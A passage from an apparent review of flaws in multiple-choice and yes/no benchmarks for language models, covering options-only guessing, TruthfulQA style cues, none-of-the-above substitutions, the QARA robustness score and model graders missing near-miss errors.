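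### Rewriting the distractors

If a model can rule out distractors because they are false, a test writer could replace them with true statements. Ovcharov tried this on 197 questions, using distractors that were correct answers to other questions from the same area of law, matched for length and type. When Sonnet was given only the options, its accuracy fell from 38.6% with the original distractors to 16.8% with the new ones.

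If the options had not revealed the answer, accuracy without the question should have dropped to about 25%. Choosing replacement wrong answers that resembled the question made them similar to one another, so the correct answer stood out. Choosing replacements that resembled the correct answer also failed to bring accuracy down to chance.

The new set is harder to exploit than the old one, although Ovcharov argues that it is just as easy because someone could avoid the options that Sonnet favors. Avoiding Sonnet's choice and guessing among the other three would succeed (100 − 16.8) / 3, or 27.7%, of the time, much less than the original 38.6%. The new set is still biased, because a model that leans toward the same options as Sonnet when it is unsure will score worse than one that guesses at random.

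In the other repair, Sonnet wrote new distractors, a second model checked that they were wrong, and the filter then removed questions with revealing options. On the 113 questions that remained, Sonnet scored 38.1% without seeing the question, compared with 27.4% with the original human-written distractors. The samples are too small to establish a difference, but the result is in the same direction as the comparison of MMLU and MMLU-Pro. A tester can avoid the risk by not using a model's own family to write its test.

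### Options that only point into the question

Without the question, the same two models did no better than chance on LEXam, a benchmark built from Swiss university law exams. On its 1,655 four-option questions, GPT-5.6 and Sonnet each scored 22.8% from the options alone. With the question included, they scored 80.8% and 64.2%, respectively.

The difference probably comes from how the options are written. LEXam puts numbered statements in the question, and each option refers to them, as in "i and iii" or "none of the statements". The longest option has 33 characters. Without the statements, "i and iii" is neither true nor false, so legal knowledge gives a model no reason to prefer it.

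This format solves only part of the problem. It moves the statements into the question, so the options-only test no longer shows them. But a model that sees the whole question may still mark each statement as true or false without using the rest of the question, such as the facts of a case. To check for that, a tester would have to show only the numbered statements and the options.

### TruthfulQA

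The best-known case of guessable options is *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), a benchmark that measures whether models repeat common misconceptions. Models originally wrote their own answers, which graders compared with lists of correct and incorrect ones. Many of the listed answers were paraphrases of each other, to help graders recognize the same claim in different words. When the lists became multiple-choice options, these paraphrases made the correct answers easier to guess.

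Turner and Kurzeja (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, describe two tricks. One is to eliminate any option that implies another, because only one option can be correct. For example, a question about the song "Puff the Magic Dragon" has three options about drugs and one about the loss of childhood innocence. Two of the three refer to smoking marijuana in different words, so neither can be the only correct answer. The other trick is to choose the odd one out, which is the correct answer in this example. On 256 questions, the second trick was right 73% of the time, and combining the two could in theory reach 79.6%. Gemini 1.5 Pro applied them without seeing the questions and got about two-thirds right, compared with 22.4% for random guessing.

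Lin, Chua and Evans (2025), in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, responded with a version that has one correct and one incorrect answer per question. They pointed out that the original scoring method considered each answer separately, so models couldn't compare options, although later testers often showed the whole list. They also argued that models had probably not been using the tricks, because nearly all of them scored higher with two options than with the full list. This is weak evidence, because guessing succeeds half the time with two options and far less often with five or six, so scores could rise even if models had been using the tricks on the longer lists.

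With only two options, a model can't look for the odd one out, but the options still differ in style. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, trained a simple classifier on six features of an answer, including its length, its use of words such as "probably", and its number of negations. Without seeing the questions, the classifier labeled 68.9% of answers correctly, compared with 50% by chance. Negation was the main clue. A quarter of the correct answers open with a phrase like "No" or "There is no", compared with 6% of the incorrect ones, because the truthful reply to a question about a myth is often that nothing happens.

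Namjoo and colleagues then removed the pairs of answers that contributed most to these differences. This left 476 of the 790 pairs, on which the classifier's accuracy fell to 52.2%. They also had a language model write 131 new pairs in which the false answer had the style of a typical correct one, and they checked these pairs themselves. A classifier built on Llama-3.2-3B and trained on all of TruthfulQA identified the true answer in only 26.7% of these pairs, so it had mostly learned style. Training on the cleaned set raised this to 45.0%, still below chance. As with UA-JudgeExam, a set that is clean by one measure can still contain clues for a different or stronger model.

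### Whether recognizing a true statement is cheating

One could object that a model which picks the only true statement from four has shown knowledge and deserves credit. Balepur and colleagues defend a version of this view, arguing that recalling facts, ruling out false statements and working out a missing question are skills a test may reasonably reward, and that students with partial knowledge use the same skills.

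The objection is much weaker for TruthfulQA, where counting negations and words is enough to beat chance. It is more convincing for UA-JudgeExam, where length and position reveal little about the answer and the models that gain most from the options are among the strongest with the question visible. Knowledge is the most likely explanation, but this has not been established, because no one has tested whether a classifier trained on style could also find the correct answers or how well Ukrainian lawyers would do without the questions.

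If this explanation is right, GPT-5.6's 51.5% is evidence that the model can often tell a correct statement of Ukrainian law from an altered one. The score does not show that the model can find the rule that applies to a given question, because it was given no questions. It also does not show that the model could state the rule unprompted. The score is poor evidence of robustness too, because the model can rule out a distractor it recognizes as false, however well that distractor fits the question.

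A high score without the question doesn't prove that a model ignores the question when it has one. The borrowed answers, which were all correct statements of law, provide some evidence on this. A model that just looked for true statements could only have guessed between them and the key. With the question visible, Sonnet scored 74.6% on those items, compared with 79.2% with the original distractors, so it was using the question. But the borrowed answers may have been fairly easy to rule out, because an answer to another question can be off topic. A harder test would use true statements on the same topic that answer a slightly different question, like the Earth's distance from the Sun in January.

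## Taking the correct answer away

In the multiple-choice tests described so far, the correct answer is always on the list, so a model can succeed by recognizing it without deciding whether the other options are wrong. The none-of-the-others test prevents this by replacing the correct option with "None of the other answers" or a similar phrase, which becomes the new correct answer. The question and the distractors stay the same.

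In *A recent evaluation on the performance of LLMs on radiation oncology physics*, Wang, Holmes and colleagues (2024) gave five models a 100-question exam in both forms. One question asks which particle an electric field cannot accelerate.

| Original options | Options without the correct answer |
|---|---|
| Neutrons (key) | None of the above (key) |
| Protons | Protons |
| Electrons | Electrons |
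| Positrons | Positrons |

A model that associates neutrons with a lack of charge can answer the original question immediately. The altered version requires recognizing that neutrons are missing from the options or working out that a field can accelerate all three remaining particles. All five models did much worse on the altered exam. Wang, Holmes and colleagues did not give it to people, who would soon have noticed that the answer was always "None of the above". The models received each question separately, so they could not use this pattern.

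### Results on MMLU and an unpublished exam

Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025), in *None of the Others*, proposed the test to distinguish reasoning from memorization. They used MMLU, which is public, and UNED-Access 2024, an unpublished set of 1,003 questions at university-entrance level. Both were available in English and Spanish, with professional translations.

Some questions can't take the new option because they already include an option such as "none of the above" or "all of the above". A script removed these, which left 13,346 MMLU questions. Nearly all the psychology questions in UNED-Access already offered "None of the other answers", so the team deleted that option and dropped only the questions where it was the correct answer. This left 950 questions.

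Sixteen models answered every question in its original and altered forms, with instructions to give only the letter of the answer. On average, they lost 57% of their accuracy on MMLU in English and 50% on UNED-Access. These losses are relative to the original score, so a fall from 0.86 to 0.40 is a loss of 53%. The table shows the results for six of the models on MMLU in English.

| Model | Original accuracy | Accuracy with "none" as the key | Share lost | Chance-corrected score with "none" as the key |
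|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 0.72 | 0.60 | 17% | 0.47 |
| o3-mini | 0.89 | 0.65 | 27% | 0.53 |
| GPT-4o | 0.84 | 0.58 | 31% | 0.44 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.86 | 0.40 | 53% | 0.20 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.78 | 0.30 | 62% | 0.07 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.66 | 0.09 | 86% | −0.21 |

The scores in the last column are corrected for guessing as before, using what Sánchez Salido and colleagues call Cohen's kappa. Random guessing would score 0. With four options, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy of 0.40 becomes (0.40 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25), or 0.20, and its original accuracy of 0.86 becomes 0.81. Claude therefore lost about half of its accuracy and three quarters of its advantage over guessing.

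The correction assumes a guesser picks every option equally often. On the altered questions, a model that always chose "none" would score 1 without reading anything, and one that never chose it would score −0.33. GPT-3.5's score of −0.21 means it chose "none" less often than a random guesser would.

### Whether the drop shows memorization

Sánchez Salido and colleagues argue that the models with the largest drops are the most likely to be answering from memory. They expected such models to lose more on public questions, and the average loss was seven points higher on MMLU, which is public, than on UNED-Access. However, the two exams cover different subjects, and UNED-Access was slightly easier for the models, which averaged 69% on its original questions in English compared with 66% on MMLU.

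They also expected larger losses in each exam's original language, because a model is less likely to have seen a translation. Their abstract reports this result, but their average losses were slightly smaller in the original language. On MMLU, which was written in English, the loss was 57% in English and 58% in Spanish. On UNED-Access, which was written in Spanish, it was 49.8% in Spanish and 50.2% in English.

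The loss on UNED-Access is evidence against the memorization account. Models could hardly have memorized the answers to an unpublished exam, yet they lost half of their accuracy on it. They may have remembered the relevant facts from other texts, but that should help on this test too, because a model that can recall that the answer is neutrons can determine that neutrons are not on the list. Models that can recognize the correct answer but can't produce it are more likely to fail.

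Students also do worse when the correct answer is missing. Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, cite an exam study by David DiBattista and colleagues in which average scores fell from 61.4% to 41.8% when "none of the above" was correct. The average accuracy of the 28 models that Tam's team tested on MMLU fell from 73.8% to 35.0%. The students and the models answered different questions, so the sizes of the drops aren't directly comparable. But the students' scores show that a test-taker can lose a lot of accuracy without having memorized the exam.

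The drop also varied by subject. The models lost 18% of their accuracy in college mathematics and 66% in business ethics. Tam and colleagues suggest that a model solving a mathematics problem calculates the answer and then finds that it is missing, while in business ethics it has to compare the options.

### Choosing the least incorrect option

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option*, hypothesize that a model compares the options and picks the one that seems most nearly right, without deciding that the others are wrong. Such a model would choose the correct answer when it is on the list and the most convincing distractor when it isn't.

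They tested seven models on knowledge questions from MMLU and MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions. For each model, they kept only the questions it answered correctly however they ordered the options, so its accuracy on the originals was 100%. When "None of the above" replaced the correct answer, GPT-4o got about 60% right and Llama 3 70B less than 25%. The models therefore chose distractors even on questions they had seemed to know well.

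Four further experiments tested the hypothesis. In one, four open models judged each option separately, answering yes or no. The models wrongly accepted some distractors, and their confidence in the most convincing of these was 84–99% as high as their confidence in correct answers. This comparison excludes rejected distractors, so it doesn't show how often the models accepted a wrong answer.

In another experiment, the team replaced the correct option with meaningless characters and told the models they could reply "no answer". GPT-4o did so about 60% of the time and GPT-4o-mini about 33%. The team reported only these two models because even Llama 3 70B had trouble following the instruction. GPT-4o still chose a wrong option for about 40% of the questions it had consistently answered correctly, which is fairly direct support for the hypothesis.

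The other two experiments used questions the models had originally got wrong. When the models could select every option they judged correct, they included the correct one in 79–94% of cases and their earlier wrong choice in 67–92%. They evidently treated both as plausible, but a model that selected all four options would score 100% on both measures, so the result also depends on how many options the models tended to select.

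Finally, the team replaced the wrong option a model had chosen with meaningless characters. The models then chose correctly in 31–58% of cases. Wang, Zhao and colleagues take this to show how much the tempting option had misled the models, but guessing randomly among the three remaining options would succeed 33% of the time. The lower results in this range are therefore not evidence that those models had ranked the correct answer second.

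*When No Answer Is Correct* (2026), a study of questions about videos, provides other evidence that models fail to detect a missing answer. It reports that six models were nearly as confident in their choices after the correct answer was removed as before. If they had detected its absence but tended to avoid choosing "none", their confidence in the remaining options should have fallen.

When the correct answer is removed, a model may choose the most famous option left. In *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B correctly chose "None of the Above" for only 3.2% of MuSiQue questions and picked a well-known name 67.5% of the time.

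### Reluctance to choose "none"

A model might reject all the distractors and still not choose "none of the above". Sánchez Salido and colleagues point out that exams often include this option but seldom make it the correct one, so a model trained on exam questions could learn to avoid it. A model may also be more likely to choose an option that gives a specific answer, since most questions ask for a person, a place or a fact.

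When Wang, Zhao and colleagues added examples in which "None of the above" was correct, GPT-3.5's accuracy on the altered MMLU questions rose from 24% to 49%, but Llama 2 13B's fell from 17% to 7%. The wording of the option also affects accuracy, even though it doesn't change what a model knows about the question. Tam and colleagues found that a Llama model with eight billion parameters was right 32% of the time when the option read "None of the above" but only 13% when it read "Answer not found". GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 48% to 38% with the same change.

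Training can reduce a model's reluctance to choose "none". Tam and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on questions with and without a "none" option, using pairs of good and bad responses. Its accuracy on ordinary questions stayed at about 63%, but on questions where "none" was correct, it rose from 28.5% to 57.7%. Much of the original failure was therefore not due to a lack of knowledge. However, the model also became more willing to choose "none" when it was wrong, and accuracy on questions that listed it as a wrong option fell from 64.1% to 54.7%.

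To separate reluctance to choose "none" from a failure to notice the missing answer, a tester therefore needs questions where "none" is offered but wrong. Tam and colleagues tested all 28 models on such questions, using "none" to replace a distractor instead of the correct answer. Average accuracy was 67.4%, compared with 73.8% on the originals and 35.0% when "none" was correct. Adding an unusual option was not enough to cause the large drop. The smaller drop also shows that the models sometimes chose "none", because a model that never chose it would have had one fewer distractor and should have done at least as well as on the originals.

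Accuracy alone does not show how often a model chose "none", so it is better to count those choices both when the correct answer is present and when it has been removed. Eltahir and colleagues did this with questions from QuALITY, removing the correct answer from 40% of them. A model that can tell whether the answer is present should choose "none" much more often when it is missing.

| Model | Chose "none" when it was right | Chose "none" when it was wrong | Difference, in points |
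|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 90% | 18% | 72 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 88% | 27% | 61 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 56% | 13% | 43 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 45% | 9% | 36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62% | 27% | 35 |

Qwen2.5-7B chose "none" more readily than Gemma 3 27B, so it would have seemed considerably more robust if the test had included only questions without a correct answer. The last column shows that the two were about equally good at telling whether the correct answer was there.

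Other tests mix the two kinds of question in a single benchmark. *WiCkeD* (Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe, 2025) replaces one option at random with "None of the above", which is then the correct answer to about a quarter of four-option questions. A model that always chose it would do no better than guessing. Across six benchmarks, 18 open models lost about 12 points on average. The drop in Tam's test was much larger, at 39 points, as one would expect given that most *WiCkeD* questions still include the original correct answer.

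Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, used the same proportion in a study of 27 models. Because they shuffled the options, they worded the new one as "No other option is correct". They found that large reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, often did better when they could see the options first than when they had to answer freely. Adding this option reduced the advantage, which suggests that part of it came from eliminating options.

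### Changing the distractors instead

A tester can also keep "none" as the correct answer and compare two versions of a question, one with more plausible distractors than the other. Any general reluctance to choose "none" should affect both versions, so if a model chooses it less often when the distractors are more plausible, the distractors are influencing its answer.

PlausibleQA provides such a comparison. Mozafari and colleagues also tested versions of the hard and easy options described earlier in which "None of them" replaced the correct answer. Hard options again lowered accuracy. The models did worse when "None of them" was correct than when the real answer was listed, and they tended to choose one of the candidate answers instead. Mozafari's team treats this tendency as evidence that the candidates are plausible, but a bias against choosing "None of them" could also produce it. The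 difference between hard and easy options is better evidence of plausibility.

*When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026) reports a larger effect. When the wrong options were random ones from elsewhere in the dataset, models correctly chose "none of the above" for 93–100% of the lists. With each question's own distractors, they did so for 79–88% of the lists from HotpotQA, whose questions require several facts, and for only 7–37% of those from ECtHR, a set of European human rights cases. Since the models nearly always chose "none" when the wrong options were random, convincing distractors account for much of the failure on ECtHR, unless some of those distractors were reasonable answers.

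### When another option becomes reasonable

Removing the correct answer doesn't always make "none" correct. Tam and colleagues give the example of a question asking for the name of an unborn vertebrate that has developed the basic structure of its kind. The correct answer is "a fetus", and one distractor is "an embryo", the stage before it. Once "a fetus" is removed, a model has some reason to choose "an embryo". A similar problem arises when the answer key is wrong, because the true answer may still be on the list after the tester removes the supposed one.

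The risk is greatest when a question asks for the best answer, because removing that answer may leave the second-best option as the best available. Elhady and colleagues trained a classifier to find such questions, which flagged about 20% of MMLU, and left them unchanged in their test. Sánchez Salido and colleagues excluded questions only because of how their options were worded, so many best-answer questions probably remained in their test.

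Second-best answers could matter a great deal for the strongest models. o3-mini originally answered 89% of the MMLU questions correctly. If it did equally well on the 20% of questions with a second-best answer, and then chose that answer every time, this alone would reduce its accuracy by 0.20 × 0.89, or about 18 of the 24 points it actually lost. The 18 points are an upper estimate, because the classifier may flag too many questions and the model would not always choose the second-best option. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the same calculation gives 17 of the 46 points lost, so most of its drop must have another cause.

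In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) replaced the correct answer in 100 MedQA questions with "None of the other answers". A clinician reviewed the altered questions, and the team kept only the 68 for which the new option was correct.

All six models did worse on the 68 altered questions, even though they wrote out their reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 63 correct answers to 57, o3-mini from 65 to 54, and Llama-3.3-70B from 55 to 29. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o each lost between 18 and 25 correct answers. These estimates are rough because there were so few questions. The confidence interval for DeepSeek-R1's drop, for example, runs from about 3 to 19 percentage points.

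Bedi and colleagues argue that a model which reasoned through each case would do equally well on both versions, so a drop suggests that the model relies on familiar patterns. The clinician's check makes it unlikely that reasonable alternatives caused most of the drop. But "none" was correct in every question that offered it, so the study can't distinguish weak medical reasoning from a reluctance to choose "none".

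### Reasoning before answering

The two models with the smallest losses in Sánchez Salido's table, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, are both reasoning models. The other models had little chance to check each option because the prompt told them to give only a letter. Part of the gap may come from that rather than from differences in knowledge.

Asking for reasoning helps some models more than others. In the radiation oncology exam, Wang, Holmes and colleagues asked the models to explain their reasoning step by step. Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy on the altered mathematical questions rose from 24% to 68%, although there were only 17 of them. The overall scores of GPT-4o and o1-preview changed by only about one point. Elhady and colleagues found that reasoning barely changed the average loss on three versions of MMLU, from 5.6 points to 5.2. Two small models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning lost only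 2.0 and 2.5 points when they reasoned.

### Results on models from 2026

Newer models still make this mistake, though usually less often. Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, removed the correct answer from 1,118 mathematics questions in MMLU-Pro and told models to abstain if no option was valid. A correct answer earned four points, a wrong one lost one point, and abstaining scored zero.

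To separate a lack of knowledge from a failure to reject the options, they also looked at just the questions each model had answered correctly in every run of the original test. With the correct option removed from these questions, Gemini 3 Flash still chose a wrong option 9.1% of the time, GPT-5 10.2% and Claude Sonnet 5 19.4%. All three had scored above 96% on the original questions. GPT-4.1-nano, a much smaller model, chose a wrong option 45.5% of the time.

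Gemini 3 Flash's failure rate rose from 9.1% to 31.2% when the instructions described only the scoring and did not mention that every option might be wrong. Changing the penalty for a wrong choice made almost no difference. If a model gives an option a probability p of being correct, choosing it with a one-point penalty is worth 4p − (1 − p) points on average, which is positive when p is above 20%. The threshold is 11% with a half-point penalty and 33% with a two-point penalty, but GPT-5-mini's failure rate stayed at about 13% with all three. Either it was confident in most of its wrong choices or it did not take the scoring into account.

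GPT-5-mini failed much more often outside mathematics. On 340 MMLU questions from many subjects, it chose a wrong option for 42.2% of those it had reliably solved, compared with 12.8% in mathematics. Kim and Jung had removed questions where another option might be valid, but such cases are harder to detect in other subjects. The two sets also differ in their number of options. These failure rates come only from lists without a correct answer, so a model that always abstained would have had a failure rate of zero.

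Eltahir and colleagues counted both kinds of error, and their results suggest that the newest models may now have the opposite bias. With reasoning turned off, Gemini 3.8 Flash missed a correct "none" 10% of the time but chose "none" wrongly 18% of the time. The result depends on how the test offers the choice. When the researchers pooled the options of five questions and mentioned "none" only in the instructions, Gemini 3.8 Flash gave an answer to 17% of the questions that had no correct option. Seven of the eight open models did so for 87–100% of them. Gemini's rate rose to 38% on the harder GPQA questions.

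## Asking a model to judge one wrong answer at a time

A tester can show a model a single answer, such as New York for the American capital, and ask whether it is correct. Unlike multiple choice, this test gives the model no other answers for comparison, so its response also depends on its threshold for answering "Yes".

Suppose a model judges each city separately and gives Washington a 90% chance of being the capital and New York a 60% chance. (Chances judged separately need not add up to 100%.) The model gets the multiple-choice question right because Washington has the higher chance. But if it judges the cities one at a time and accepts any answer above 50%, it accepts both. A threshold of 70% would prevent this mistake, but it might also make the model reject correct answers that it rates below 70%. A yes-or-no test therefore depends both on how well a model distinguishes right answers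 from wrong ones and on its threshold for accepting an answer.

A list of options can also help a model find an answer it would otherwise miss. In *The Shape of Wisdom* (2026), three models with seven to nine billion parameters chose the correct answer from a list for 52–60% of the questions they had gotten wrong when answering freely. A single proposed answer doesn't help in this way unless it is correct.

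### The QARA score

Mozafari and colleagues used PlausibleQA for a test of this kind, which they call QA Robustness Assessment, or QARA. Each prompt contains a question and one candidate answer, and the model must select "Yes" or "No" to indicate whether the answer is correct. The model also answers each question freely, and only the questions it answers correctly count toward its score. Without this rule, a model could lose points for accepting a wrong answer to a question it couldn't answer itself.

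Let P(c) be the plausibility score of candidate c, and let χ(c) be 1 if the model rejects the candidate and 0 if it accepts it. The score for question q is

R(q) = Σ P(c) χ(c) / Σ P(c)

where both sums run over all the question's candidates. The QARA score is the average of R(q) over the questions the model answers correctly.

Suppose New York has a plausibility of 90, Philadelphia 60 and Memphis 30. A model that accepts New York and rejects the other two scores (60 + 30) / 180, or 0.50. An unweighted count would give it 0.67 for rejecting two out of three. With the weighting, accepting New York lowers the score three times as much as accepting Memphis.

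The weights are relative to the other candidates for the same question. Plausibilities of 9, 6 and 3 would give the same 0.50, although nobody would find those answers convincing. The formula also depends on the distances between plausibility scores, which are less reliable than their order.

### Results on PlausibleQA

Mozafari and colleagues tested five models from 2024 on 1,000 questions with ten candidates each. They report a success rate, which they describe as the percentage of questions where a model knows the answer and is robust against the wrong candidates.

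| Model | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 33.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 34.3% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 36.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 46.2% |

This description doesn't specify how many of the ten candidates a model must reject to count as robust. If it must reject all ten, a model can reject most wrong answers and still have a low success rate. A model that rejects each candidate independently 88.7% of the time will reject all ten about 30% of the time, and one that rejects each candidate 92.6% of the time will reject all ten about 46% of the time. A difference of only about four percentage points in how often models reject a single answer could therefore explain the gap between the bottom and top of the table. These figures are only a guide, because real errors probably cluster on certain questions.

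Mozafari and colleagues grouped the candidates by plausibility score (up to 33, 34 to 66, and 67 or higher) and found that models rejected wrong answers less reliably as plausibility rose. A general preference for "No" can't easily explain this pattern, since it would apply to all three groups. However, some of the most plausible candidates may be correct, and accepting those isn't a mistake. The models were also less robust on hard questions than on easy ones, possibly because they were less sure of their own answers.

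The QARA score had little relation to how accurately models answered freely. Spearman's correlation was −0.1 when a response had to match the recorded answer exactly and 0.1 when it only had to contain that answer. The corresponding Pearson correlations, which measure how closely two quantities follow a straight line, were −0.07 and −0.28. Mozafari and colleagues conclude that robustness is independent of accuracy. If the correlations were calculated across the five models, they are weak evidence for this, because with so few models even a Spearman correlation of 0.9 is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

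### A model that always says "No"

Every answer in this test is wrong, so a model that always says "No" gets a perfect QARA score. Counting only questions the model can answer doesn't prevent this. A model could answer "Washington" when given no candidate, reject New York, Philadelphia and Memphis, and then reject Washington too if asked to judge it.

This might explain why the smallest model had the highest success rate. Llama 3.2 3B may have been better at recognizing wrong answers, or it may just have said "No" more often. The PlausibleQA experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because the models judged only wrong answers.

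Evidence from another task makes the second explanation credible. In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) asked 29 models yes-or-no questions about words such as "might" and "probably". For example, if Savir might be at a party, is it probable that he will be there? The correct answer is "No", because something can be possible without being probable. For other questions, the correct answer was "Yes". The table shows results for questions without negation.

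| Model | Correct when the answer was "Yes" | Correct when the answer was "No" |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 23.4% | 93.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.5% | 50.4% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 99.7% | 3.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 89.2% | 87.0% |

Llama 3.2 3B had the highest success rate on PlausibleQA, and Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest. On the yes/no questions tested here, the 3B model led the 8B model by 43 points when the correct answer was "No", but its average lead across the two columns was only 11 points. A tendency to answer "No" could also explain much of its apparent advantage on PlausibleQA, but this is an inference from a different task. Another small model, Qwen3 0.6B, nearly always said "Yes". Claude Opus 4.7, a much newer and larger model, did well on both kinds of question.

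The larger Llama model can also lean toward rejection. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) compared different wordings of the same questions about legal texts. One version might ask whether a clause was "Valid" or "Void", and another might ask whether it was valid, with "Yes" and "No" as the options. On 3,394 English questions, Llama 3.1 8B chose the first option, such as "Valid", 2,915 times, but the equivalent "Yes" only 2,003 times. The other four models in the study also moved toward rejection with the yes/no wording.

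Braun attributes this to a preference for the word "no", but another result suggests otherwise. When the question was whether the model disagreed that the clause was valid, "No" meant that the clause was valid. If Llama 3.1 8B had been consistent, it would have answered "No" 2,915 times, but it did so only 1,390 times. It seems to have tended to reject the statement, whether that required a "yes" or a "no". The original wording may instead have favored the first option because of its position. Either way, a model's readiness to reject an answer depends on the task and the wording, so the figures from the logic questions can't be used to correct the PlausibleQA scores.

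### Including correct answers

The remedy is to mix correct answers with the wrong ones and report both the share of correct answers the model accepts and the share of wrong answers it rejects. PlausibleQA already records a correct answer for every question. The QARA score counts only questions the model has answered correctly, so a model that rejects the recorded answer contradicts its own earlier answer.

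The table shows four invented models.

| Model's behavior | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Average | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always says "No" | 0% | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| Usually says "No" | 30% | 95% | 62.5% | 30% |
| Distinguishes answers well | 90% | 85% | 87.5% | 85% |
| Guesses at random | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A test with only wrong answers would rank the model that always says "No" first and the one that is good at telling right answers from wrong ones third. Averaging the two rates corrects this, but a model that always gives the same answer and one that guesses at random both score 50%. Hasan and colleagues instead use the lower of the two rates, which they call the floor, so a model that always gives the same answer scores zero.

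Adding one correct answer per question and reporting overall accuracy would not be enough, because with ten wrong candidates per question, a model that always says "No" would still be right 91% of the time. A single score can also hide differences in the kinds of errors models make. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (2026) compares automatic graders that decide whether an AI agent's work meets each criterion in a list. Two of the graders had overall scores too close to tell apart, but one wrongly rejected about 45 more items than the other each time it graded the set.

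Models can also accept wrong answers too often. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested how well models check their own answers to questions about medical images. The odds of a checking error were 56 times higher when the answer was wrong than when it was correct. At that ratio, a model that wrongly rejected 2% of correct answers would wrongly accept about 53% of incorrect ones. A test with only correct answers would reveal only the 2% error rate.

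A tester could also try to expose a model that always gives the same answer by asking, in half of the questions, whether a candidate answer is incorrect rather than correct. The results can depend on how the negative question is worded. In the study by Hasan and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 78.5% of the time when the negative question used "incorrect" or "invalid", but only 17.5% of the time when it used "not correct" or "not valid". "Is it not correct that...?" can be read as asking the model to agree that the answer is correct, so a "Yes" may mean the opposite of what the tester intended.

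### Comparing models on different questions

Reporting acceptance and rejection separately does not fix another problem with the QARA score. Each model's score covers only the questions that model answers correctly, so two models' scores may be based on different questions. The questions a weaker model answers correctly will tend to be the easier ones, on which models are also more robust.

Suppose two models each reject 90% of wrong answers on easy questions and 60% on hard ones, and each is scored only on the questions it answers correctly. The weaker model answers 40 easy questions and 10 hard ones correctly, so its average is (40 × 90 + 10 × 60) / 50, or 84%. The stronger model answers 50 of each correctly, so its average is 75%. The weaker model appears more robust only because a smaller share of the questions it answers correctly are hard.

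This may have helped Llama 3.2 3B too, but it can't account for the whole ranking, because Llama 3.1 8B came last, behind both models with around 70 billion parameters. A fairer comparison would use only the questions that every model answers correctly. This favors questions the weakest model can answer, so the tester should also report results separately for easy and hard questions.

### Distractors with supporting arguments

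A wrong answer may be harder to reject when an argument comes with it. Tang, Sundar and colleagues (2025), in *From Test-taking to Cognitive Scaffolding*, tested this with ESTBook, a collection of 10,576 questions from the SAT, GRE, GMAT, TOEFL and IELTS exams. They asked models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5, to accept or reject a distractor presented with a rationale.

For example, one question gives the sum of three consecutive odd integers as 111 and asks for the smallest. The correct answer is 35, because 35 + 37 + 39 = 111. Someone who writes the integers as x, x + 1 and x + 2 gets 36 instead. A rationale for 36 could therefore be correct except for its first line. To reject it, a model has to detect that the integers in the calculation are 1 apart instead of 2, or that 36 isn't odd. Claude made the same mistake in its equation when it solved the question itself.

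Models that solved questions well did not always reject the distractors. Tang and colleagues report that GPT-5 and Claude did notably worse when they had to judge distractors and their rationales. Partly true distractors caused especially large drops on questions about word meaning. Models also accepted numbers that were only an intermediate result of a calculation, and options that combined exact keywords from a passage into a conclusion the passage didn't support.

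Tang and colleagues divide each task into three steps. For a calculation, the model identifies the type of problem, writes an equation and computes the result. Distractors caused most failures at the middle step, where the model must connect the question to a particular equation, table or piece of text. The researchers think models tend to construct a reason a distractor could fit instead of checking whether it does.

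They conclude that solving and rejecting are independent abilities. The results show that one can't substitute for the other, but full independence is less certain. Models were weak at the middle step even when they solved questions without a distractor. On calculation questions, for instance, they formulated the mathematics correctly only 49–56% of the time. The same weakness may therefore cause some failures to reject a distractor.

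All the options in this test were wrong, as in PlausibleQA, but the notable result here is a low score. A tendency to say "Yes" could explain the failures, but a tendency to say "No" could not, because it would have raised the scores. The test had no version with the same distractors but without the rationales, so it doesn't show how much the rationales added to the difficulty.

### Grading near misses

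Models often grade other models' answers, and the wrong answers can be very close to correct. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models, mostly from 2024, which both solved problems and graded one another's solutions. The problems included 2,347 in mathematics, 1,196 knowledge questions and 901 questions on reasoning in ordinary language. The grader was given one solution at a time without the recorded answer, wrote out its reasoning, and judged the solution correct or incorrect. Each grader was given a balanced mix of right and wrong solutions where possible, so the researchers could report acceptance and rejection separately.

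Wrong solutions from stronger models were much harder to detect. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama 3.1 8B but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B. This comparison used only problems that every model had gotten wrong at least once, so the stronger model's errors did not simply come from harder problems. Graders accepted most correct solutions, whichever model wrote them.

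Zhou and colleagues found that weaker models more often made visible mistakes, such as contradicting themselves. A stronger model might overlook a case early on and then reason consistently to a wrong answer. Faulty answer keys could also contribute to the difference, because they mark some of a strong model's correct solutions as wrong.

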